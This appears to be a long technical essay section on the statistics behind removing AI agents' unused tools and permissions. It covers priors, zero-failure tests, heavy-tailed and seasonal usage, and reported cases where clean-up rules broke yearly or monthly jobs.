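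An operator can make a better estimate if similar agents have had the same tool for some time. Suppose they averaged one use a year, with a standard deviation between agents of two uses a year. The gamma distribution then has a = mean²/variance = 0.25 and b = mean/variance = 0.25 years. The chance that a new agent will use the tool within a year is 33% at first. After 90 days without use, the chance of use in the following year is 24%, and after a full year without use it is 14%.

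Now suppose the other agents also averaged one use a year but were much more alike, with a standard deviation of half a use. Then a = 4 and b = 4 years. The chance of a use within the year starts at 59% and falls only to 57% after 90 days without use, because the rate was already fairly well known.

An agent's own history can serve the same purpose. Suppose a tool was used 24 times over two years and then not used for 90 days. With a = 24 and b = 730 days, the chance of at least one use in the 90 days after that gap is 92%. A 90-day rolling rule would still remove the tool, because it depends only on the latest gap. To justify the removal, the operator would need a reason to think that demand had ended.

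There are a few ways to get such a prior wrong:

- The similar agents may not be similar. A different model is enough to change which skills an agent opens, as happened in the smart-contract audits.
- The records may come from agents that had already lost the tool. If a revocation rule has been running for a year, many of the agents could not have used the tool even when they needed it, and the average will be too low.
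- Yearly counts differ between agents partly by chance. Under the Poisson model this chance variation is equal to the mean, and the operator has to subtract it from the variance of the counts before calculating a and b. Otherwise the prior will exaggerate how different the agents are.

Vendors' figures can't replace these records. Oso found that active workers used 17% of their permissions over 90 days, but many combinations of a and b fit that single figure and give different forecasts for the following year.

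Although much depends on the prior, Winkler and colleagues argue against falling back on the rule of three and treating its upper bound as a cautious estimate. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for the test's false-positive rate, and using that bound as the estimate gives a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder. A prior based on medical advice gave an expected false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which makes the chance 5.3%. The upper bound was therefore the less cautious estimate for Casey, because it made a serious illness look about a third as likely.

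The same thing can happen with an idle tool. An operator who plans on twelve uses a year, because the bound allows it, will keep nearly everything. This avoids breaking the agent's work but does nothing to limit what a hijacked agent could do with the tool. The error also grows when someone adds up bounds for many tools. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining rule-of-three figures compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%. For forty tools with no recorded use, bounds of twelve uses a year each would add up to 480 expected uses a year. The forecast from the full distribution is a better basis for a decision, provided the operator is open about where the prior came from.

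### Counting tasks instead of days

Engineers face a similar problem when they have to show that a product is reliable before selling it. In a zero-failure test, they run n units and accept the product only if none of them fails. If each unit has probability R of passing, all n pass with probability R^n. Setting this equal to 1 − C, where C is the desired confidence, gives the number of units they have to test:

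n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In an example from ASTM, testing 22 units without a failure demonstrates 90% reliability with 90% confidence. Demonstrating 95% reliability with the same confidence takes 45 units without a failure.

For an agent, each task is a unit, and a task that needs the capability counts as a failure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tasks need the capability, the agent has to complete 299 tasks in a row without needing it (the formula gives 298.07 for C = 0.95 and R = 0.99). This again assumes that the agent uses the capability whenever a task needs it.

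The test is strict. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same 299-trial rule and finds that an event with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, passes only about 22% of the time. So an operator who tests a tool that 1 task in 200 needs will usually see it used within the 299 tasks and will keep it.

An operator may want a rule that tolerates one recorded use, because some uses are only exploratory calls. At 90% confidence and 99% reliability, an ASTM plan that allows one failure takes 388 units, compared with 230 for a plan that allows none. Checking many tools together also takes more tasks. With the correction from Colombi and colleagues, checking 40 tools at a 1% limit and 95% confidence takes about 670 tasks, and checking 1,000 permissions takes about 990. The number of tasks rises slowly because it depends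 on the logarithm of the number of tools or permissions checked.

The test shows almost nothing when there are very few tasks. When the skill library deletes a skill after five attempts in a row without selection, those attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, only that the agent would select the skill in more than 45% of attempts. They can't show that the skill is rarely useful, though deleting it may still improve results, as deletion did in the experiments by Tam and colleagues.

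*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, says that the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect enough failures to measure its reliability. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information about the failure rate than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Idle capabilities present the same problem, since the ones an operator most wants to judge have the fewest recorded uses.

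Engineers get around this by testing parts at higher temperatures or voltages, so that they fail sooner. The equivalent for an agent is to give it tasks chosen because they might call for the capability. As NIST notes, an accelerated test needs a model to translate its results back to normal conditions. Staged tasks can show that a tool helps when the occasion arises, but not how often that will happen in real work.

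If an agent works at a steady pace, a removal rule can count either tasks or days and give the same bound. An agent that completes 3,000 tasks a day gets through 270,000 in 90 days, and if none of them uses the tool, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one use per 90,000 tasks. The agent completes 90,000 tasks every 30 days, so this bound is the same as twelve uses a year, even though it sounds much more impressive. Counting tasks instead of days increases the numbers for the window and the horizon by the same factor.

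Counting days and counting tasks give different bounds when the agent's pace changes. Suppose the agent completed 10 tasks a day for 90 days without using the tool, and will complete 1,000 a day over the next 90. Counting days still suggests at most three uses in that period. Counting tasks suggests at most three uses per 900 tasks, which allows up to 300 uses in the next 90,000. The task count is the better guide here, because the need for a tool usually comes from the work. It is also better for dormant agents, because their count stays at zero however many days pass.

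Task counts can also mislead, because tasks close together in time tend to be alike. If a busy agent completes 299 tasks in an hour and all of them are invoices from the same batch, the operator has learned only that invoices from that batch don't need the refund tool. The formula is valid only if the tasks are independent draws from everything the agent will be asked to do, and these are not. Counting days instead covers a wider range of work, though it still misses a yearly job that falls outside the window.

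ASTM lets engineers measure "time" in hours, cycles of use or calendar time, depending on the product, and NIST counts the hours a system is switched on when it tracks repairs. For an agent, the closest equivalent is the number of days on which it did some work. A practical rule could set two minimums, for example 299 tasks and 60 working days. The task minimum would stop the rule from acting on an agent that has barely run, and the day minimum would stop one busy afternoon from counting as a quarter's evidence.

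## Heavy-tailed demand

The previous calculations are for an agent that uses each tool at random times and at a constant average rate. A real agent may instead send most of its calls to a few tools and rarely use the rest. It may also use a single tool in bursts separated by long gaps. Both patterns are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values (a huge call count, a very long gap) are far more common than under an exponential distribution.

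When calls are spread unevenly across tools, many tools go unused in any log of ordinary length. Bursty use is a different pattern, in which a tool with a long record can go unused for months and then be called again. The two are easy to confuse, because a log that mixes busy and rarely used tools looks bursty even if the agent uses each one at a steady rate.

### How agents divide their calls

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code used 54 tools, and the top three (running shell commands, reading files and editing files) accounted for over 80% of its calls. Codex used 31 tools, and its top three accounted for 95%. The sample of developers is narrow because the researchers recorded their own use.

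*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 28.5 million tool calls that coding agents made on public GitHub repositories. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls and shell commands 37.4%. Delegating to other agents, planning, memory, browsing and other rare uses made up about 2.6%, which is still some 740,000 calls. Each percentage covers a category rather than a single tool, and nearly all the sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot.

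A tool with a small share of calls can still matter in many sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) studied developers who had agreed to publish their agents' logs and found that Claude Code invoked a skill in 28% of its sessions. Sessions in the data average about 110 tool calls. If each session that invoked a skill did so only once, skills would account for only about 0.25% of calls, and a ranking by call count would put them near the bottom.

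The shares also depend on how finely someone divides the tools. An agent can list a folder, publish code or delete a database through the same shell tool. If the operator grants permission for each command separately, even the most used tool will include many rarely used permissions.

Agents may use nearly every useful tool in a benchmark. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 158 tools for working with desktop applications. The models called, at least once, 131 of the 133 tools that the researchers judged useful for the benchmark's tasks. That tells us little about deployed agents, because the researchers had generated many of the tools from solutions to the same tasks. The two uncalled tools both worked, and the researchers suspect that the models didn't try because the tasks that needed those tools were so complex.

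Download figures are an even weaker guide. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 published tools and found download counts for 3,854 of the servers that package them. The top 1% of servers accounted for 79.3% of downloads on NPM, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and 42.9% on PyPI, its Python counterpart. But downloads measure installations rather than calls, so a server that few people install may still be in constant use. Stein also warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

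### What 1,000 calls leave unseen

Suppose an agent has 100 tools, and each tool's share of calls is proportional to 1/rank. The top tool gets twice as many calls as the second and 100 times as many as the last. The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/100 is about 5.19, so the rarest tool's share is 1/(100 × 5.19), or 0.19%. The chance that none of 1,000 independent calls uses it is (1 − 0.0019)^1000, or about 15%.

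If the shares fall as 1/rank² instead, the rarest tool gets only 0.006% of calls, and the chance of missing it is 94%.

| After 1,000 calls | Shares fall as 1/rank | Shares fall as 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|
| Top three tools' share of calls | 35% | 83% |
| Chance that the rarest tool is still unseen | 15% | 94% |
| Expected number of unseen tools | 4 | 63 |
| Chance that the next call goes to an unseen tool | 1.1% | 1.6% |
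| Unseen tools that the agent will use in the next 1,000 calls | nearly all 4 | 12 |

Claude Code's calls in *TraceLab* look more like the second column, at least at the top of the ranking. But the top three tools' share of calls is little help in estimating how often the agent uses the fiftieth tool, which is the sort a revocation rule removes.

An operator who removed every tool the agent hadn't used after 1,000 calls would remove about 4 tools in the first case and 63 in the second. The agent would soon have called nearly all of the 4, but only about one in five of the 63. So a rule that removes few tools can still remove mostly tools the agent would have used.

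A thousand calls is only about 22 sessions of work for a coding agent, at the *AgentLogs* average of 45.6 calls per session. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest tool used at least once, the operator would need about 1,550 calls in the first case and 49,000 in the second.

### Estimating what the log has missed

In practice the operator doesn't know the shares, and may not even know how many tools the agent would use if it could. The statistician I. J. Good published a way around this in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next call goes to a tool not yet seen is

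number of tools used exactly once / total number of calls

The number of tools an agent has used exactly once, divided by the number of calls in its log, estimates the chance that its next call will go to a tool it has never used. Suppose a tool receives a share p of calls and the log contains n calls. The chance that all n calls miss the tool and the next one picks it is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that the tool appears exactly once in the log is np(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing this by n gives almost exactly the first expression. This holds for every tool, whatever its share, so it also holds for the total over all tools.

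Suppose a log holds 20,000 calls and 40 tools appear in it exactly once. The estimated chance that the next call uses a tool not in the log is 40/20,000, or 0.2%. If the agent makes 500 calls a day, a policy that allows only the tools in the log will deny about one call a day.

That log covers 40 days, and the policy would permit 99.8% of calls. The agent runs about 11 sessions a day and averages 45.6 calls per session, so even a 0.2% denial rate would affect roughly one session in 11. The estimate doesn't measure how serious these denials are. A denial might block a search that the agent can easily do another way, or it might stop the task.

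The estimate also doesn't show which unseen tools the agent will need, or how many there are. If no tool appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic for the same reason that zero recorded uses don't prove a zero rate.

Good-Turing estimation assumes that the calls are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The next call must be like another random draw from the process that produced the log. Agents' calls often violate this assumption.

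One violation is that calls cluster within a session. In the earlier example of twelve calls during one build repair, the log-reading tool doesn't count as used once, even though it was needed on only one occasion. Counting sessions instead of calls fixes this. The number of tools used in exactly one session, divided by the total number of sessions, estimates how many tools not used before will be used in the next session.

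Suppose the 20,000 calls came from 440 sessions. Besides the 40 tools called only once, another 25 were called several times but within one session, so 65 tools were each used in only one session. The estimate is then 65/440 new tools per session, or about 1.6 a day at 11 sessions a day, compared with one a day when counting calls.

A change in the agent's instructions is harder to correct for. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) examined files in which developers tell coding agents how to work in a particular repository, and found that agents used repository-specific tools almost only when the file mentioned them. If someone adds a tool's name to the file, its chance of use may jump, and counts from the old log can't predict that. The estimate holds only while the agent's instructions and work stay much the same.

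### How steady tools produce bursty-looking data

Suppose demand for each tool has a constant rate, but the rate differs between tools. If the rates follow the gamma distribution from the previous section, the pooled data will have a heavy tail.

If we pick a tool at random on some date and wait for its next use, the chance that the wait is longer than t is (b/(b + t))^a, by the previous section's formula. The wait therefore follows a Lomax distribution. For large t, this chance falls as a power of t, which is much slower than an exponential.

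If someone instead pools every gap in a long log, busy tools contribute more gaps than quiet ones. The pooled gaps still follow a Lomax distribution, but with exponent a + 1 rather than a.

In the earlier example, rates average one use a year with a standard deviation of two, so a = 0.25 and b = 0.25 years. The pooled gaps average one year. About 30% are shorter than 30 days, compared with 8% under an exponential distribution with the same average. About 1 in 100 is longer than ten years, compared with 1 in 22,000 under the exponential. The agent uses each tool at a steady rate, but an analyst might conclude from the pooled gaps that it works in bursts.

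This matters when a tool has its own usage record. The earlier tool was used 24 times in two years and then not at all for 90 days. If demand for it is steady, only about one gap between uses in 20 should last that long, so the operator has some reason to suspect a change. If the agent uses the tool in bursts, 90-day gaps may be normal.

The standard deviation of the gaps between a single tool's uses, divided by their average, shows whether its use is bursty. The ratio is about 1 for steady random demand, near 0 for a tool that runs on a fixed schedule, and above 1 for bursty use. Estimating the ratio takes a fair number of gaps, and the tools that a revocation rule threatens usually have few.

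### When one tool's own gaps are heavy-tailed

The standard model for very long gaps is the Pareto distribution. The chance that a gap lasts longer than t is (m/t)^α, where m is the shortest possible gap. A smaller α gives a heavier tail, which makes very long gaps more common.

Suppose the tool has already been silent for time T. The chance that it stays silent for a further time H is the chance of a gap longer than T + H divided by the chance of a gap longer than T. The m cancels, which leaves

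chance of no use for a further H = (T / (T + H))^α

At α = 1, a tool that has gone unused for T years has an even chance of being used again within the next T years, whatever the value of T. The chance that it will be used within the next year falls to 5% when T/(T + 1) = 0.95, which takes 19 years without use.

This matches the figure for a = 1 in the previous section because the formula is the same, but here it describes how the agent uses the tool rather than an operator's uncertainty about a steady rate.

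Only the ratio of silence to horizon matters, so one table covers every horizon:

| Accepted chance of a use within the horizon | Silence required, α = 0.5 | Silence required, α = 1 | Silence required, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 horizons | 1 horizon | 2.4 horizons |
| 20% | 1.8 horizons | 4 horizons | 8.5 horizons |
| 5% | 9.3 horizons | 19 horizons | 38.5 horizons |

The heaviest tail requires the shortest period of non-use before removal, because very long gaps between uses are common when α is small. A tool that has gone unused for a while is therefore probably in the middle of a long gap. It may well be needed again eventually, but not soon.

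Bursty demand gives removal rules a justification that they lack under steady demand at a known rate. If the gaps between uses follow a Pareto distribution, the chance of a use tomorrow is roughly α/T after T days of silence, so it falls as the silence continues. But this doesn't support a 90-day threshold in particular. If α = 1, an operator who will accept a 20% chance of a use in the next year has to wait through four years of silence before removing the capability.

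The average gap is also a poor basis for a limit here. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the recorded average tends to keep growing as the log gets longer. A rule such as "remove the tool after three times its average gap" would then depend heavily on the length of the log.

### Gaps measured in comparable systems

None of these agent studies reports how many days a tool goes between uses. The closest comparison is probably "Serverless in the Wild", a 2020 study of Microsoft's cloud functions by Mohammad Shahrad and colleagues. A cloud function is a small program that the provider loads when something calls it. The provider then keeps it in memory for a while, because reloading it would delay the next call, a problem known as a cold start. Unloading idle functions works like a rolling revocation rule with a limit of a few minutes.

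The researchers examined two weeks of calls from July 2019. About 45% of applications averaged one call an hour or fewer, and 81% averaged one a minute or fewer. The busiest 18.6% received 99.6% of all calls. Few applications had gaps between calls that resembled steady random demand. Some were called at nearly regular intervals, and many were called much more irregularly.

Cloud providers at the time typically kept every idle application loaded for the same fixed period, such as 10 or 20 minutes. Shahrad and colleagues replaced this with a limit based on each application's own history. Their system records the application's idle times up to four hours and keeps the application loaded for about the 99th percentile of those times. If calls to an application never come in quick succession, the system unloads it immediately after each call and reloads it shortly before the next predicted one.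 For applications that are usually idle for more than four hours, the system uses a time-series forecast. If the record shows no clear pattern, it uses a standard fixed limit.

In simulations, a fixed 10-minute limit used about as much memory as the new rule but caused about 2.5 times as many cold starts at the 75th percentile of applications.

An operator could set a separate limit for each of an agent's tools in the same way, which should work well for tools with a long record. But estimating a 99th percentile directly takes about 100 gaps, and a tool used once a quarter produces only four a year. Two weeks of cloud data are also too short to measure how common three-month gaps are. Mistakes do less harm in the cloud, where the next call reloads the function automatically, whereas an agent that has lost a permission may have to wait for a person to restore it.

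*TraceLab* reports a different kind of gap, the time between an agent finishing its work and the user's next message in the same session. The median was 1.4 minutes, the average 46.7 minutes, the 90th percentile 20.6 minutes and the 99th percentile 13.9 hours. An exponential distribution with the same average would have a median of 32 minutes and a 99th percentile of 3.6 hours. So most of the gaps were much shorter than steady demand would produce, and a few were much longer. The longest gaps may be missing, because a gap has no recorded end if the user never came back.

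These gaps cost money because model providers store the processed conversation for a limited time. If the user returns too late, the model has to process it all again. Zhu and colleagues calculated what different time limits would achieve:

| Time limit | Share of stored text still available when needed | Storage for paused work, relative to active work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 |
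| 5 minutes | about 94% | about 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 |

Extending the window from one minute to five gains almost nine percentage points, while extending it from five minutes to an hour gains fewer than five and needs 2.7 times the storage. Longer windows for agents' tools probably have diminishing returns too, although the right limit depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Power laws, lognormals and the choice of window

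The Pareto distribution is a power law, and researchers have argued for years over whether bursty human activity follows one. In a 2005 article in *Nature*, the physicist Albert-László Barabási argued that the gaps between a person's emails follow a power law. He attributed this to how people choose what to do next. If they always take the most urgent task on their list, most tasks get done quickly, but the least urgent ones can wait a very long time.

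Barabási reported that the density of the gaps falls roughly as 1/t. The exponent of a density is one higher than the α used here, so α is near 0 in his result. Such a power law can hold only for gaps up to some maximum length, because otherwise the probabilities would not add up to 1.

Daniel Stouffer, Dean Malmgren and Luís Amaral reanalysed the same emails and argued that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the gaps follow a bell curve, fitted better. Barabási and his colleagues defended the power law in a reply. The two distributions can look very similar over most of their range and differ mainly in the longest gaps, which are also the rarest in any log. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman encountered the same problem in 2009 when they re-examined 24 data sets that others had described as power laws. For many of them, they could not rule out a lognormal.

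The choice between a Pareto and a lognormal model can make a large difference to an operator. Suppose half of the gaps between a tool's uses are longer than 7 days and 10% are longer than 90 days. A Pareto distribution with α = 0.63 fits both facts, and so does a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. After 90 days without use, the chance of a use within the next year is 64% under the Pareto model and 82% under the lognormal. That chance falls to 5% after about 12 years without use under the Pareto model and 39 under the lognormal.

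So the dispute matters a lot to anyone who wants to be nearly certain that a tool won't be needed again. It matters much less to someone deciding whether 90 days of non-use is long enough for a one-year horizon, because under both models the tool is more likely than not to be needed again within the year.

The gaps in *TraceLab* seem at first to favour a power law. They fit a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.6 between the median and the 90th percentile, and with almost the same α between the 90th and 99th percentiles. A lognormal that matches the median and the 90th percentile would put the 99th percentile at about 3 hours, but the actual figure is 13.9 hours.

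Three percentiles are too few to settle the question, however, and the last one, 13.9 hours, may simply reflect the length of a night away from work. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for email in 2008. In their model, people send messages at random during bouts of activity that follow daily and weekly cycles, which produces heavy-tailed gaps without any priority list. If they are right, the formula (T/(T + H))^α can mislead an operator badly, because it treats a long gap as a sign that the next use is far off. A tool that people use only in office hours has been unused for more than two days by eight o'clock on a Monday morning, but they will probably need it within the hour.

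## Seasonal and calendar-driven demand

The office-hours tool follows a weekly calendar, and other capabilities follow a yearly one. An agent might file a tax return every January, close the accounts every quarter, or handle a rush of returned gifts after Christmas. For these, the date predicts the next use better than the time since the last use does.

The Poisson model can handle demand that varies with the date if λ(t) replaces the constant rate λ. Statisticians call the result a non-homogeneous Poisson process. The expected number of uses in a window, Λ, is the area under λ(t) over that window, and the chance of no use is e^(−Λ). When the rate is constant, Λ equals λT and the chance of no use is e^(−λT), as before.

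Suppose a shop's agent uses its refund tool 24 times a year on average, with 20 of those uses in December and January and 4 spread over the other ten months. At a constant rate of 24 uses a year, the chance of no use in 90 days would be 0.3%. But a 90-day window between February and November contains about 1.2 expected uses, so the chance of no use is 30%. By the rule of three, an operator needs a window with about three expected uses before non-use is informative. That window is 9 days long in December or January and 227 days long in the other ten months.

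Demand during a seasonal surge still varies randomly from day to day, whereas a fixed-date job, such as filing a tax return, happens once, on or near a known date. Other events only look periodic. If an agent had to rebuild a failed server in March two years running, the timing is probably a coincidence.

### Jobs that run once a year

Suppose an agent needs a permission for a job that runs one day a year, and an operator audits the agent's permission use once, on a date unrelated to the job. If the audit covers 90 days, the chance that it includes the job's date is 90/365, so it misses the job 75% of the time. An audit covering 180 days still has a 51% chance of missing it.

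| Window | Chance of missing a yearly fixed-date job | Chance of no use under steady demand of one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 75% | 78% |
| 180 days | 51% | 61% |
| 270 days | 26% | 48% |
| 365 days | 0% | 37% |

The two columns start out close together but diverge as the tool sits idle. Under steady demand at a known rate, the chance of a use in the next 90 days is 22% however long the tool has been idle. For a yearly job whose date the operator doesn't know, that chance is 33% after 90 idle days, 49% after 180 and 95% after 270. So the longer the tool goes unused, the sooner the agent will need it, which is the opposite of what happens with heavy-tailed gaps.

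Real audits also tend to happen on fixed dates. An operator who looks back 90 days every 1 April will always see a January tax filing but never a November one. Auditing every quarter doesn't fix this if the operator acts on each audit separately, because at least three of the four will miss any yearly job. If the operator waits and removes only capabilities that went unused in all four windows, the windows together cover 360 days of the year.

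A rolling 90-day rule removes an agent's permission to file an annual return every year. If the agent files on 31 January, it loses the permission on 1 May, nine months before the next filing. A hijacked agent can't use the permission during those nine months, but the agent also can't file the next return if nobody remembers to restore the permission in January.

### Quarterly jobs and the 90-day limit

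Calendar quarters last 90 to 92 days, so a 90-day limit is almost exactly the wrong length for a quarterly job. For one that runs on the first day of each quarter, the dates in an ordinary year are:

| Last run | 90-day limit reached | Next run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 April | 1 April |
| 1 April | 30 June | 1 July |
| 1 July | 29 September | 1 October |
| 1 October | 30 December | 1 January |

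In the first row, the outcome depends on whether the job or the removal happens first that day. In the other rows, the agent loses the permission a day or two before it needs it.

A one-off audit is unlikely to miss a quarterly job, because only 5 of the 365 possible audit dates (1.4%) leave a 90-day window without a run. A rolling rule effectively holds an audit on every date, including those five. A 90-day limit that spares the quarterly jobs in a single audit will therefore still remove capabilities they need once it is automated.

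Raising the limit to 92 days isn't enough either, because the dates of quarterly jobs can shift. A job that runs on the first working day of each quarter will run on 1 October 2026 and then on 4 January 2027, 95 days later.

### Reported breakages

The closest reported cases to a scheduled agent involve Power Automate, Microsoft's service for building small automated programs called flows. *How to automatically re-enable flow using Power Automate* (mofumofu_dance, 2020) describes an update that turned off flows after 90 days without a run (60 in some cases), with seven days' notice. The owner of a flow that ran once a year then had to turn it back on by hand.

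Several people complained about this in a forum thread that hilary_stoupa started, *Prevent unused Flows from being turned off*. Her flow was rarely used but business-critical, and the warning went to an email address she seldom checked. Another user, who relied on a flow for an important annual process, found that a flow turned back on after a shut-off would be turned off again in a week unless it ran. That user couldn't run the flow just to keep it on, because it was connected to live systems.

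A published Microsoft rule, quoted in the forum post *Can anyone tell me what's the limitation on a free Microsoft power automate account?*, is less strict. Owners get an email after 90 days and have another 30 to respond, and some paid plans are exempt. Those 120 days should be enough for a quarterly flow but are too few for a yearly one.

Users found ways around the rule, such as running the flow every month and having it stop immediately unless it is April. One person in the thread replaced ten flows that had each run every four to six months with ten that ran daily or weekly, so in that case the rule increased the load on Microsoft's servers.

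The best first-hand account of actual damage comes from databases. An index helps a database find rows quickly, but the database has to update it whenever the data changes, so administrators like to delete unused ones. In Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Unused Indexes* (2018), a consultant describes deleting an apparently unused index on a table of 2 billion rows. Four days later, the processor had been running at 100% for an hour because a report that ran on the first of each month needed the index. The usage data went back only two weeks, so it didn't include the report's previous run. A random two-week window misses a monthly job about 54% of the time.

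All of this evidence is anecdotal, and none of the cases involves an AI agent. People post about clean-ups that broke something and rarely about the ones that didn't, and none of these sources includes figures for either kind. The forum posts show that Microsoft disabled yearly flows, but not that anyone missed a deadline as a result.

A stronger reason to expect trouble is that some organisations delete unused accounts in less than a year, so a yearly job can lose its account between runs. The University of Michigan's *How to keep non-uniqname AD accounts active* covers service accounts, which programs use to log in. The university disables such an account after 90 days without use, deletes it after 120 and purges it after 300. If a program uses its account only on 1 January, the university purges the account on 28 October, and somebody has to create a new one before the next run.

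### Windows that cover a full cycle

The non-use window protects a periodic job only if it is at least as long as the longest gap between runs, including any delay. Database administrators already do this for shorter cycles. Brent Ozar Unlimited (2020) waits for over a month without reads before recommending that a customer drop an index, so that month-end processing can appear in the usage data. SQLServerCentral advises waiting as long as a quarter if many reports run only at quarter end.

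AMIS's *Use it .. or lose it. On Application and Feature decommissioning* warns against retiring an end-of-year report as unused when the investigation did not cover December to February. Oracle's *DBMS_AUTO_INDEX* documentation gives a default of 373 days before the database deletes an unused index that it created automatically. Oracle may have chosen that number because it is a leap year plus a week. Oracle's *automatic indexing cheat sheet* adds that the database drops manually created indexes only if the customer sets a period, and gives 600 days as an example.

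AWS's analyzer can be set to at most 365 days, which leaves no slack for yearly tasks. Even a week of slack probably isn't enough for many office jobs. If a company files a return on 1 March one year and on 15 April the next, the gap is 410 days, which exceeds even Oracle's limit.

### What a second year adds

Suppose a 400-day log contains a single use of a permission. That use could be the annual tax filing or a data migration that will never happen again. Either would produce one use, so the operator can't tell from the log which it was. A review window that covers a full yearly cycle therefore prevents the removal of permissions needed once a year, but it also keeps permissions left over from one-time jobs for more than a year.

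A second year distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose the operator initially considers them equally likely and expects a yearly job to skip or badly miss its date one year in ten. If the anniversary passes without a use, the chance that the job is yearly falls from 50% to 9%.

A use near the anniversary largely rules out the one-time explanation, but it could still be a coincidence. If random demand averages one use a year, the chance that the next year contains exactly one use, and that it falls within a week of the anniversary, is (15/365) × e^(−1), or about 1.5%. This pattern is therefore strong evidence of a yearly job if the operator already had reason to suspect one for that permission. It is much weaker evidence if the permission was picked out of a long list, because about 15 of every 1,000 permissions with random demand at this rate would show the pattern by chance.

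Even two years of usage records aren't enough to tell whether something is useless. In *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, Eder, Junker and colleagues (2012) monitored a damage-prediction system at the insurer Munich Re for over two years and found that 25% of its methods (small units of code) never ran. They called these methods "unused" rather than "unnecessary" because telling the two apart takes knowledge of the business.

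### Records that are too short

Many systems don't keep enough data to find a yearly pattern. Google Cloud, for example, bases its recommendations on 90 days of permission records, and an algorithm can't learn from them that an agent files a return once a year.

Google's use of other customers' records can help when companies do the same task at different times. If their yearly stocktakes are spread across the year, about a quarter will fall in any 90-day period, and a model could learn which permissions they require. But if every company files the same return in the same week, no company's last 90 days of records will include it for about three quarters of the year. Training on older data might help, but the signals Google lists concern which permissions belong together, not when people use them.

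The operator can fix this by saving the data before it disappears. Google lets customers export the usage data behind its recommendations, and Brent Ozar Unlimited recommends saving index statistics daily because a restart erases them. To find yearly patterns, the operator only needs to store whether the agent used each permission in each month. For 1,000 permissions over two years, that comes to only 24,000 yes-or-no entries, though the operator has to wait two years to collect them.

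### Finding the date without waiting

Fixed-date jobs are often written down, so an operator can check for them before removing a capability. The agent's task scheduler lists its scheduled jobs, and tax authorities and regulators publish their deadlines. A schedule usually shows when a job will run but not which permissions it requires, so the operator also needs the record of an earlier run or a rehearsal on a test system. Someone should also confirm that the job is still needed, since a forgotten job can keep running for years.

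A new agent has no earlier run, but someone else may have done the same work before. If an employee or an older agent closed the accounts last January, their log probably shows which systems the job touched. The log may also include access that the new agent doesn't need, because the employee had other duties or the older agent used broader tools. Redgate's *Index cleanup* recommends searching support tickets, code history and old chat messages to find out why a database index exists, and asking the team that last worked on the feature. The same search would work for a permission that nobody can explain.

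The operator can also ask people in advance how often they expect a capability to be used. In *Feature Profiling for Evolving Systems*, Juergens, Feilkas and colleagues (2011) gave each feature of a program its own limit, the time, counted in working days, after which it would be "astonishing" if nobody had used it. The limit might be a year for producing a balance sheet and "never" for a feature that takes over when another system fails. This is much better than a single limit for all features, because non-use then counts as evidence only when somebody expected use.

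People estimated use poorly in that study, also at Munich Re. Their expectations differed from actual use in 40% to 53% of cases, depending on who was asked, and staff were surprised by over 70% of the features that nobody had used. Some of that surprise may have been premature, because the monitoring lasted only five months and a feature used once a year has a 58% chance of going unused in a random five-month period. Even so, an owner's claim that "we need that every year" is more convincing when a date and a document support it.

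Once the operator finds a yearly job, the removal rule needs to exempt it. Alibaba Cloud advises customers to dismiss the warning about a standby account, and the same advice applies to identities that do month-end or quarterly work. Customers can also create rules that archive such warnings automatically. Google has a blocklist for Sensenmann, its system for proposing the deletion of unused code. Norman (2023) gives the example of a program last used over a year ago and reports that engineers review each proposed deletion.

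An exemption with no end date can outlast the job it protects. It should name an owner and expire shortly after the next run is due, so that the owner has to renew it. The expiry date has to depend on when the job runs, not on when the account was created. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft 365* guidance, service accounts created since 5 January 2026 expire one year after creation. An account created on 10 January for a job that runs every 15 January would expire five days before its second run unless someone renewed it.

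For a job with a reliable date, the operator can go further and grant the permission only around that date. An agent that files a return on 31 January could have the permission from 15 January to the end of February, which is 45 days a year instead of 365. The owner should test the access when it begins, while there are still two weeks to fix any problem.

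## Telling the end of use from a long pause

Most capabilities have no schedule to check. If an agent used a tool every few weeks for two years and then stopped, the operator has to judge whether the agent will use it again. Biologists have the same problem with a species that nobody has seen for decades, and shops have it with customers who stop buying. Methods developed in both fields use the whole record of sightings or purchases, not only the time since the last one.

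### Gaps that are still running

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, also applies to the gaps between uses of a tool. The survival function S(t) is the share of gaps that last longer than t. The hazard at t is the rate at which gaps that have lasted until t end at that point. Under steady demand, the hazard is constant and equal to the demand rate. If gaps follow a Pareto distribution, the hazard falls as the gap lengthens. If the tool is needed for a yearly job, the hazard rises as the job approaches.

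An operator can't estimate S(t) from only the finished gaps in a log, because the latest gap for each tool usually hasn't ended. Statisticians call such a gap censored, meaning we know only its minimum length.

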